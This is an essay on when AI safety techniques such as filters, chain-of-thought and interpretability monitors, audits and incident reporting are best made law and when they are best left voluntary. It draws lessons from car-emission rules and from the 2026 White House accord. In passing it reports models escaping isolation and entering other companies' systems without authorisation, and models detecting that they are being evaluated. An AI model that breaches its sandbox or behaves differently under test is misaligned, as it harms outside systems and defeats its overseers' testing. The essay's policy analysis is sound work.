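# When to Require AI Safety Techniques and When to Leave Them to Voluntary Adoption

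## What it means to require a safety technique

AI safety techniques include alignment techniques, which are methods for making a system pursue the aims its developers and users have in mind, and monitoring techniques, which track what a system does, writes or computes to catch harmful behaviour. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already use many such methods, mostly by choice. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a document describing how the company plans to manage risk as its models grow more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal duties.

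Legislators often take up a safety technique when some developers already use it and others do not. Developers also differ widely in how much they reveal about their safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well those safeguards work across the many real uses of AI. A legislator can write a mandate, which is a legal duty, backed by a penalty, to use a technique, reach a result or follow a process. The alternative is voluntary adoption, where developers use the technique without a legal duty, out of self-interest or because of a public pledge, customer demand or fear of lawsuits.

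Choosing a mandate still leaves its form open, and the form does a good deal to determine what happens if the technique disappoints.

### Four kinds of rule

A technology standard names the device or method that developers must use. To stop chatbots from helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, the law might order every developer to run a particular monitoring program on every conversation. An inspector can easily check whether the program is running, but developers must keep running it even after users learn to get round it. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives a narrower example, in which the law could require a chatbot to reply with details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves.

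A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method open. For the weapons case, the law might allow a model to give usable advice in no more than one of every 100,000 attempts by expert testers, and let each developer choose how to meet that limit. That freedom can shrink quickly as the rule gets more exact. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) illustrates this with plants beside a railway line. One rule requires the railway to keep them from becoming a fire hazard, and another requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both set results, but the three-foot rule leaves the railway much less to decide. The paper treats technology and performance standards as two ends of a spectrum, with many mixtures in between, such as a rule that names a device but lets a firm use another if it can show equal results.

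Performance standards also need something to measure. A regulator can measure a smokestack's emissions continuously, but has to predict a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown because meltdowns are so rare. Help with a biological weapon looks more like the reactor case. The figure of one in 100,000 would describe the testers' attempts, and someone would still have to argue that it is informative about real attackers' attempts.

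Process rules require planning, testing or record-keeping rather than a particular device or result. For example, the law might require a developer to test a model for weapons knowledge before release and record what it found and what it did about it. Coglianese and Crum call this management-based regulation. In their description, the firm usually draws up a plan for finding and tracking its risks, puts protective procedures in place, documents changes and keeps the plan up to date, often with auditors checking. Governments have used this approach for food safety and chemical plants, where sites differ too much for one set of instructions to suit them all. Its weakness is that a developer can carry out every step and still release a dangerous model.

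Disclosure rules require a firm to publish or report what it does and what has gone wrong. For example, a developer might have to tell the regulator within days whenever its chatbot gave someone dangerous instructions. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two laws of roughly this type, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025. They require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for those that don't. Both laws combine process and disclosure duties, but neither requires a particular monitor or sets an allowed failure rate.

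### Following the technology or forcing it

Any of these rules can be technology-following, requiring only what has already been shown to work, or technology-forcing, requiring by a set date a result that no product on sale yet achieves.

A forcing rule can set either a performance standard or a technology standard, as Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) explain in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, a study of American car rules. Lawmakers can set a level that current products cannot reach, as Congress did for car exhaust in 1970, or they can require a technology that engineers have not finished developing. For AI, a forcing performance standard might give developers three years to cut successful attacks on their safeguards to a tenth of today's rate. A forcing technology standard might give them the same three years to build a monitor that detects deception in a model's internal computation.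 A following rule would only require every developer to run the kind of filter that the most careful developers run now.

Both approaches have a known weakness. Lee and colleagues point out that firms have little financial reason to invent something better when a rule only requires them to install existing technology, even if it calls for the "best available" technology. A forcing rule requires the regulator to judge what an industry is capable of inventing, and a bad guess can commit firms to a technology that costs too much or never meets the goal.

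A following rule also needs a test of when a technique is mature, meaning that its effect, reliability, side effects and cost are known well enough to require it of every firm covered. A good result in one laboratory is not enough, since a filter that suits a company with thousands of engineers may be a poor fit for one with forty. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed the use of state-of-the-art alignment techniques as a likely future safety standard, and called such practices "nascent".

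### Early and late errors

A legislator who decides on thin evidence can make two kinds of error. An early error is requiring a technique that turns out not to work, or not to work in the form required. A late error is failing to require a technique that does work, so that avoidable harm continues. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon can entrench measures that do nothing and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, quotes a stronger warning from an earlier edition of the international report that if capabilities leap ahead, waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all.

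A legislator who is right that a technique works can still commit an early error by writing the wrong version of it into law. The kind of rule also affects which error is more likely. A disclosure rule can waste effort on useless paperwork, but it cannot lock in a bad monitor because it does not specify one. For the same reason, it does not prevent the late error, since a developer can comply by truthfully reporting every year that it does not use a technique that works.

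### What a law could require

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) separates training and design methods, which are meant to make a system safe, from monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, which limit the harm when a system is imperfectly aligned. Seven methods cover most of what a law on frontier models might require.

After a model has learned from a very large body of text, developers train it for intended behaviour on examples and on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the kinds of answer people rated highly more likely.

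Tests for dangerous abilities give a model tasks such as finding flaws in software or answering laboratory questions about pathogens. The developer can compare the results with a threshold and decide whether to release the model, and with what safeguards.

Input and output filters are programs that screen what a user types and what the model produces. They can block a request for bomb-making instructions before the model processes it, or withhold the answer afterwards.

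Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read these steps for signs that the system is planning to mislead someone or do harm.

Researchers examine a model's internal workings by looking at the numbers it computes while producing an answer, rather than at anything it writes. They search those numbers for patterns that accompany behavior such as deception, and can build a monitor that raises an alarm when such a pattern appears.

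In an outside audit, people who do not work for the developer examine its model or its conduct. They may test the model themselves, or check whether the developer has followed its stated procedures and the law.

Incident reporting means filing a report with a regulator or in a shared register when an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. Collecting the reports in one place lets people spot a fault that turns up at several companies.

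A law that requires audits or incident reports is already a process rule or a disclosure rule. For the other five techniques, the legislator still has to choose the form of the rule. A law on filters, for example, could tell developers to use a filter, cap the rate of harmful answers at a level they could not in practice meet without one, require a written plan for screening requests, or make developers publish whether they screen requests.

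### Why cars and pollution, and where the comparison fails

Nobody has decades of experience with AI mandates, so people who argue about them draw on older industries. *Unsafe at any AUC* takes its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry. The 2026 paper argues that engineers can judge safety only in the context of use, so it treats a model as one component of a larger system, whose safeguards may lie outside the model. Bommasani and colleagues count seat belts among the cases in which rules supported both innovation and public trust.

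The comparison is supported by the fact that, in all these industries, part of the harm falls on outsiders. People who have never owned a car breathe exhaust, and the victim of a fake intimate image suffers harm that the developer of the image generator does not. Buyers may not reward a firm for reducing such harm, or even for protecting the buyers themselves. Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage, as Arbel (2026) recounts in *Catalytic Regulation*, an essay on AI policy.

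Firms also know more about their products than regulators do. Carmakers understood their engines better than any official could, and Bommasani and colleagues say that frontier developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks.

Around 1970, the US government used two new agencies to require cleaner exhaust and better crash protection from the same carmakers. The industry opposed both requirements, and the technologies were unproven and unfinished. The results differed sharply. Lee and colleagues call this about as close to an ideal "natural experiment" as a historian could want, since the industry was the same in both cases. However, there are only two cases, and the agencies differed as well as the technologies.

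One difference between AI and cars that matters for the timing of a rule is that AI changes much faster. New cars still have recognisably the same three-point seat belt that Volvo introduced in 1959. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and that developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers.

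The other difference is that an AI system may react to being tested. Models can often detect that they are under evaluation, which Bommasani and colleagues warn could lead testers to underestimate the harm a model would do after release. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them, but engineers had to write that software, whereas a model can learn to tell a test from real use without anyone intending it. Physics also explains what a crash does to a car, so a car that survives a crash at 100 km/h should survive a slower one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) makes this comparison and finds no equivalent theory behind AI tests, so a model can pass one and still behave unsafely in daily use.

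These differences affect some kinds of rules more than others. Fast change causes the most trouble for technology standards, because the methods they name go out of date. Unreliable tests most weaken performance standards, which depend on accurate measurement. Coglianese and Crum conclude that AI regulation should rely mainly on process rules, though they would allow prescriptive rules for well-understood problems.

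### Four answers

Those who would leave techniques to voluntary adoption argue that developers know their own systems best and that a law could lock in methods that will soon be out of date. Others would make a technique compulsory, but only once it is mature. Supporters of disclosure and safety plans would first require developers to show how they manage risk and report what goes wrong, and would choose techniques only after seeing that evidence. The most demanding approach is to set binding standards, with a deadline, before the technology exists. Its supporters believe developers will not invent the technology quickly enough unless they are required to have it.

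## The case for leaving techniques to voluntary adoption

Supporters of voluntary adoption argue that developers will choose better AI safety techniques if no law chooses for them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published several versions of this view in 2026. One of them, *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026), argues for limiting new governance to clear market failures and to cases where a lack of settled rules is holding back important development.

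The case rests on four premises. Developers know the techniques best, and the techniques change faster than rules do. Requiring one method keeps developers from using better ones. Finally, reputation, customers, insurers and lawsuits already push developers towards safety, so a mandate would add costs but little protection.

### Knowledge, speed and lock-in

A developer can see how often its monitor raises false alarms, how much it slows the product and how users try to get around it. A regulator would have to learn most of this from the developer. President Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, when he told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into models this complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

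The premise is largely true, but a company can know about a danger and still not act on it. In 2026 an OpenAI model got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months earlier. If that report is right, people at the company had the relevant knowledge but did not make the decision. OpenAI's own *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, from June 2026, also says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, rather than private companies acting alone.

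The second premise, about speed, has good evidence behind it. Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at Cato, warned in the Washington Examiner against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology". Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological change had helped make the House AI task force's proposals obsolete before Congress had enacted them.

This objection applies mainly to technology standards. A law that requires an outside evaluator to check whatever monitor the developer uses would become outdated much more slowly, because it does not specify the monitor's design.

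Lock-in would be a problem even if legislators could update the law every month. Suppose a law requires a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, and a developer then invents a better one that works on the model's internal computations. The developer still has to run the old monitor, and its lawyers may see little reason to pay for both. Legislators can allow substitutes that work equally well, but then someone has to judge whether a substitute qualifies, and current AI tests are often too weak to determine this.

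Voluntary adoption has a similar problem, though. Arbel points out that a company that publishes a new safety technique cannot stop its rivals from copying it. The rivals then benefit from research they didn't pay for, so a developer that sees safety as a selling point has a reason to keep its best methods to itself. As a result, a better technique can stay out of general use even when no law discourages its adoption.

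### Reputation, customers, insurers and courts

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because the other three show only that mandates have drawbacks, not that developers will adopt good techniques without them.

Arbel's main example in favour of voluntary adoption is Volvo, which let its competitors use the three-point seat belt and built one of the best-known car brands on its reputation for safety. He also cites the American nuclear industry, which set up its own body to spread safety norms after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, before regulators had written those norms into rules. These cases show that firms sometimes act before they are required to, but they are weaker evidence that the rest of an industry will follow. Federal law required seat belts in new American cars nine years after Volvo made its belt standard, so we can't tell how far the market would have gone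 without a mandate.

Customers reward the kinds of safety they can see. A bank will drop a chatbot that gives its clients false account balances. It has much less reason to drop one that would help a stranger make a pathogen, and it would probably never find out. Business customers can ask for an audit against an existing private standard, which the startup AIUC drew up with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Insurers could charge less for systems that pass, but they set prices from past losses, and nobody has useful loss records for the rarest and worst accidents.

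Lawsuits put some pressure on developers. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI faced a class action in California. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. That uncertainty may make a company cautious in general, but it gives little guidance on which technique would protect the company in court. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a bad enough accident could cost far more than that.

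Commercial pressure can also work against safety. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and worsen serious harms from AI. Karpf criticizes Amodei's proposals but agrees with him on this point, and concludes that the public cannot rely on the industry to restrain itself.

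### A model of pledges and penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to examine when a race of this kind needs outside control. In its model, two developers compete for a large prize, such as market dominance. Each takes safety precautions either in every round or in none. Precautions cost money and slow the work down. A developer that skips them moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

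The prize is so much larger than the income along the way that the main results depend only on these two numbers. If both developers skip precautions, they still share the prize but reach it *s* times sooner. They do better than two careful developers when *s*(1 − *p*) > 1, or equivalently when *p* < 1 − 1/*s*. In the paper's main runs, *s* is 1.5, so the cutoff is a risk of about 33%.

A developer that skips precautions while its rival takes them does better still, because it wins the whole prize. The model assumes that developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, so carelessness spreads whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78%. When *p* is between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though both developers would be better off if both were careful. Han and colleagues argue that only this middle range needs governance.

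The paper then adds a penalty that slows down any developer who skips precautions. At full strength, it cuts a careless developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful one. This works in the middle range of risk, but it also makes developers cautious across much of the range below 33%, where taking the risk would have benefited both. This is what over-regulation means in the paper. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only risky projects, but it would need to know the risk in advance, and early in a technology's life it usually doesn't.

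Pledges offer a way around this problem. Before the race, the developers can agree to take precautions, and the agreement holds only if both accept. The rival that kept its word, or an outside institution, can penalize a developer that agrees and then cheats, but a developer that refuses to pledge may take risks without punishment. In this version, most developers willing to pledge take precautions only when the other side has pledged too, which protects the honest ones.

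When developers can choose whether to sign a pledge, those that openly take risks dominate if the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful developers sign the pledge, keep it and punish those that break it. At higher levels of risk, careful developers dominate without needing a pledge. The regulator never has to estimate the risk, because developers reveal their intentions by signing or refusing.

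The result depends on the penalties. When punishing a cheat hurts the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign the agreement and then break it. A weaker penalty from an outside institution also gives worse results in the middle range. With no penalty, a cheat could race ahead while its partner slowed down to honour the agreement. Han and colleagues stress that developers need an effective way to punish violators, and suggest that damaging a violator's public reputation might work.

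Voluntary adoption probably works better in the model than it would in the real world, for two reasons. In the model, cheats are always caught, but a real developer's rivals cannot see which precautions it skipped. A disaster in the model also harms only the developer that caused it. If outsiders were harmed too, fewer risks would be worth taking, and the case for leaving developers alone when they take risks openly would be weaker.

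### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models under test got into places they were not meant to reach. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation.

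The accord asks each company for four layers of control. The first is monitoring of its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking. The second is an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and makes sure problems get fixed. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The fourth is a committee of independent directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

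This leaves the choice of technique entirely to the developer, as supporters of voluntary adoption would want, but it also limits what an audit can find. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces the wording, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Because the company decides what it intends, a weak filter could pass if it blocks everything its designers meant it to block.

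Duball reports that the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes one of its terms as "police yourselves". But the text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start.

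The White House has since added some pressure. In October the leaders of its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting of incidents or inadequate fixes. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting. In December the six companies accepted dates for the first steps. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its board committee's first meeting.

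These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised, but they cover only the beginning of the work. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a date. Deutscher also notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that their existing safeguards do not always work.

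In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute's Londoño (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. He does not support every voluntary scheme or oppose every law. He says that a voluntary testing framework "won't reassure anyone" if it is unpublished (quoted in a Cato Institute notice about one of his commentaries, *Cato's Londoño*). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) argues that a federal AI law could help consumers and industry, provided it replaces the patchwork of state laws.

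Of the elements in Han and colleagues' model, the accord has the pledge and part of the means of detection, but no penalty. Two weeks earlier, Karpf had raised the same problem with Amodei's plan for METR, an independent evaluator, to monitor Anthropic. Amodei compared the plan to banking supervision, and Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties.

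### How earlier pledges fared

Pledges without legal penalties can succeed. Carmakers largely kept a 2016 promise to make automatic braking standard in the United States. AI companies have a more mixed record of keeping such pledges.

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. These included outside testing, research on ways to label AI-generated content, and protection against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Sixteen companies had signed by mid-2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had disclosed publicly. The average was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest score at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

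A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the study could count only what companies had made public, and security teams have good reasons to say little about their defences. But if outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise, the company risks little damage to its reputation by breaking it.

Other promises from the period were easier to check. OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to its safety team, but Arbel writes that the team got only 1% to 2%. At a British summit in November 2023, 28 governments and leading AI companies jointly committed to safety tests before release (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks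 below those limits. Most leading developers published a framework, so the Seoul pledge changed companies' written policies.

The frameworks were easy to revise. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

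Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. Since 2023, the company had promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The new version no longer commits Anthropic to pausing alone. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

These reasons may be sincere. They match the middle range of Han and colleagues' model quite closely, where each developer would accept precautions if its rivals did but loses by taking them alone, so they are an awkward defence of voluntary adoption. Two companies that had volunteered for strict limits said, in effect, that they could not promise to keep them without some assurance about their competitors.

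Newer pledges have not provided that assurance. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They commit less firmly to outside testing, promising to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which could mean carrying on as before. All signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has force only where an authority has adopted such standards.

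The declaration contains no deadline or penalty. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the declaration, and the United States did not. In early December, several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, met in Britain and agreed to ten more principles, called the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether these are binding.

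### Paying for adoption

A government can make a technique more profitable without requiring it. Arbel calls this "catalytic regulation" and proposes it partly because American politics leaves little room for mandates.

His first proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax incentive to work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, and so do the large AI developers. The credit is meant to influence where they spend the next dollar, for example which research team gets a new cluster of chips.

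It is hard to decide what counts as safety research. Many safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is, so a company could collect the tax credit for work it would have done anyway. Arbel acknowledges the problem and proposes audits. He also argues that elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would not be worth the damage to a company's reputation. That seems too optimistic, because a company could describe ordinary engineering as safety work on a tax form without an elaborate scheme.

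A second credit would go to customers. A business that bought a certified AI system might get 10% of its usage costs back, which would give certified developers a price advantage. Since the credit would depend on where the system was sold, it could also influence foreign developers. Arbel compares it to American tax advantages for energy efficiency, which led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign their products.

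Certification still requires officials to decide which techniques or results deserve the certificate, which is much of the problem that voluntary adoption was meant to avoid. A mistake would probably do less harm than a mistaken mandate, because a developer with a better method could give up the credit and keep using that method. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

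Agencies could similarly give priority in government purchasing to developers with strong safety records, and offer them faster security clearances or access to government data. Arbel notes that this could matter even to the largest companies, citing a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. But it would also give officials more discretion over which AI companies prosper. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) already worries that the government's power to sanction these companies has few clear limits.

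Arbel would add public honours, such as a presidential medal for safety research. He points to a voluntary American workplace safety programme whose participants have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Safer workplaces may be more likely to apply, so the gap does not show how much the programme itself reduces injuries.

Arbel accepts that rewards alone may not bring every developer up to a high standard. A company that expects to win a market by moving quickly can turn down the credit, the contract and the medal. But if enough of its competitors adopt a technique, courts may come to treat that technique as part of reasonable care, the standard that negligence law applies. The company could then be sued for damages for leaving it out, even though no statute required it.

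## The case for requiring only what has been shown to work

A company that left out a standard safety technique can be sued for negligence, but only after harm has occurred. Supporters of technology-following rules would require the technique by law as soon as there is good evidence that it works, without waiting for harm. Until then, they would let developers choose whether to use it.

### What waiting for evidence protects

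Requiring a technique before it has been shown to work can create false assurance. Suppose a law requires a monitor that caught 95% of requests for weapons advice in its inventors' tests but catches only 40% in ordinary use. Every developer that runs it complies with the law, and customers and officials may become less vigilant. If developers also dropped other precautions because they had the approved one, the public could be less safe than with no rule.

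A useless monitor also costs money to run, and the engineers who maintain it could be building something better. Small developers suffer most, because much of that cost doesn't depend on how many customers a company has.

Rules based on good evidence are also more likely to survive in court. American judges can strike down an agency's rule if the agency cannot show that the evidence supports it. When they do, firms that spent money early to comply are worse off than those that waited, so firms learn to wait next time.

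This approach worked well for car diagnostics. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) recounts that General Motors and Ford chose to put computers that check a car's emission controls into their 1981 models. California's regulators could therefore inspect working products before they wrote a rule. They saw the potential, expanded what the systems had to check, and then made them compulsory.

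### "Practicable" car standards

A lawyer for Los Angeles County once took a very strict view of what counts as shown to work. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a county supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold there. According to the National Research Council, the lawyer advised that any such requirement would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market".

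Federal law later adopted looser tests. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a car safety standard has to be practicable, meet a safety need and be stated in objective terms. Courts have taken "practicable" to cover both engineering and cost, but not to require that the equipment already be on sale. When carmakers challenged a rule on airbags, a federal appeals court held in 1972 that the federal safety agency could require equipment the industry had not finished developing. The court still sent the rule back, because the agency had not described the crash-test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get consistent results.

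Later rulings added limits. In 1978 an appeals court found parts of a truck brake standard impracticable. In 1979 another appeals court said the agency must consider how the public will react, because safety devices don't protect anyone if drivers disconnect them.

By these standards, a regulator could require an AI monitor before every developer was using one, but it would have more trouble defending the requirement if the monitor's performance depended on who tested it.

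### "Adequately demonstrated" and the carbon capture dispute

The Clean Air Act has a similar test for power plants and factories. Harvard EELP (2024), an environmental law programme, explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must identify the "best system of emission reduction" that is "adequately demonstrated", taking account of cost, energy needs and other effects on health and the environment. The agency then bases the emission limit on the cuts that system can achieve, though a plant can usually meet the limit in some other way.

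Two 1973 rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington gave the phrase much of its meaning. In a case about cement plants, the court let the EPA consider what plants could fairly be expected to achieve in future, as well as what they already did. In the other, it described a demonstrated system as one that is reasonably reliable and efficient without being exorbitantly expensive. The EPA can therefore project from limited experience, and most of the argument since has been about how far it can project.

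Carbon capture equipment separates carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust so that operators can store it underground. The EPA's *Carbon Pollution Standards for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* (2024) announced limits under which coal plants that stay open long term, and new gas plants that run most of the time, would have to control 90% of their carbon pollution. Part of the agency's evidence came from Boundary Dam, a Canadian coal plant where one unit has used capture equipment since 2014. The equipment has captured about 90% of the carbon dioxide at times, but stoppages have kept its long-run average well below that.

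The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued from this kind of record that 90% capture was not adequately demonstrated "at scale" and that plants could not meet the limits. Two environmental groups, CATF and NRDC (2025), replied that the EPA had been right in 2024 and that its plan to repeal the limits relied on a new and unlawful standard for what counts as demonstrated. The two sides disagreed about the equipment and about how much one can infer about a whole industry from a few plants.

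In September 2026 the Trump administration's EPA repealed the limits on existing coal plants and the carbon capture requirements for certain new gas plants. A draft of the repeal had called carbon capture impractical for the country's coal plants, as reported in April (Chemnick 2026, *Power plant repeal*). The agency said the repeal would save the industry more than $300 billion (Daly and McDermott 2026, *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*). Twenty-one states and several cities challenged it in court on 1 October. The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November, and the court had not ruled on its merits by 3 November (Jones 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*).

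The same technology therefore passed the EPA's test in 2024 and failed it in 2026. The change of administration probably explains more of this than anything engineers learned in between. The new administration's lawyers will probably have to criticise a technology it has promoted at other times, as SEJ's *Trump’s Power Plant Air Rule Revives Old Carbon Capture Dispute* (2026) points out. A requirement for evidence leaves officials a lot of discretion unless the law spells out what the evidence must show.

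### California waits for two devices

California tried a more exact version of the approach in the 1960s. *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009) describes a rule under which the state would not require exhaust controls on new cars until it had certified at least two devices that each reached a set emission level at a reasonable cost. The state asked for two to avoid giving the first inventor a monopoly.

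This gave carmakers a reason not to develop a working device, because submitting one would bring them closer to having to fit one to every car. Few buyers would pay extra for cleaner exhaust, so a carmaker gained little by succeeding and saved money as long as nobody else succeeded either. At the very least, it had a reason to keep quiet about its research until the state had certified two devices made by others.

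In March 1964 the large carmakers said they could not meet California's new standard until 1967. Three months later the state certified four exhaust devices, all from independent manufacturers, and this certification made the standard compulsory for 1966. In August the carmakers announced that they had developed engine changes superior to the add-on devices and would also have them ready for the 1966 models. They used none of the four certified devices.

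The rule put cleaner cars on the road a year earlier than the carmakers had said was possible. But it needed inventors who did not make cars, and many of them then left the field, saying, according to Miller and Solomon, that the process was too unreliable to justify the investment. California later switched to technology-forcing rules.

The carmakers' sudden progress also raised suspicions that they had been holding back together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued their trade association and the four largest American companies. According to a later appeals court ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1981), the complaint alleged that since at least 1953 the companies had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls, to install them only on a date they had all accepted, and to limit publicity about their research. It also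 alleged that they had agreed three times to postpone an installation date.

No court decided whether this was true. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970), and the companies settled in October 1969 without admitting anything. The settlement barred them from exchanging unpublished technical information about pollution controls and from filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission standards.

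The government argued that a carmaker that knew its rivals' progress could slow its own research to the pace of the industry "laggard". Regulators relied on the industry's account of what was possible, so a joint statement could hide one company's lead. The Ninth Circuit neither endorsed nor rejected this theory. Even without a conspiracy, each carmaker had its own reason to wait.

A government can avoid part of this problem if another government goes first. The National Research Council notes that Europe required new emission controls only after they had succeeded in the American market. But American regulators had created that market with rules that went beyond the technology then on sale.

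### Who has to produce the evidence about AI

An independent inventor in 1964 could buy a car and attach a device to its exhaust. An outside company can similarly build a filter that screens the inputs and outputs of an AI model it pays to use. But it cannot build a monitor for a closed model's internal computations unless the developer gives it access. Testers find out whether a model's safeguards work by trying to get past them, and many developers' terms of service restrict such attempts.

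This is why the AI debate about "evidence-based policy" matters for technology-following rules, although much of it concerns evidence of danger. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must be "based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several such statements, including one from a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, which said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

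A legislator who wants to require a safety technique needs evidence that the danger is serious and evidence that the technique reduces it. Either can exist without the other. Everyone might agree that models could help someone make a pathogen but disagree about whether any filter reliably prevents this, and a good filter might exist for a danger that turns out to be small. Most of the public argument has been about the danger.

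The 2025 California report that Bommasani helped to write requires less certainty than the phrase "evidence-based" might suggest. Bommasani and colleagues accept historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. They think the science of AI evaluation is too immature for the randomised trials that medicine can often insist on. They also recommend policies that would generate better evidence, such as reporting harmful incidents and protecting outside researchers.

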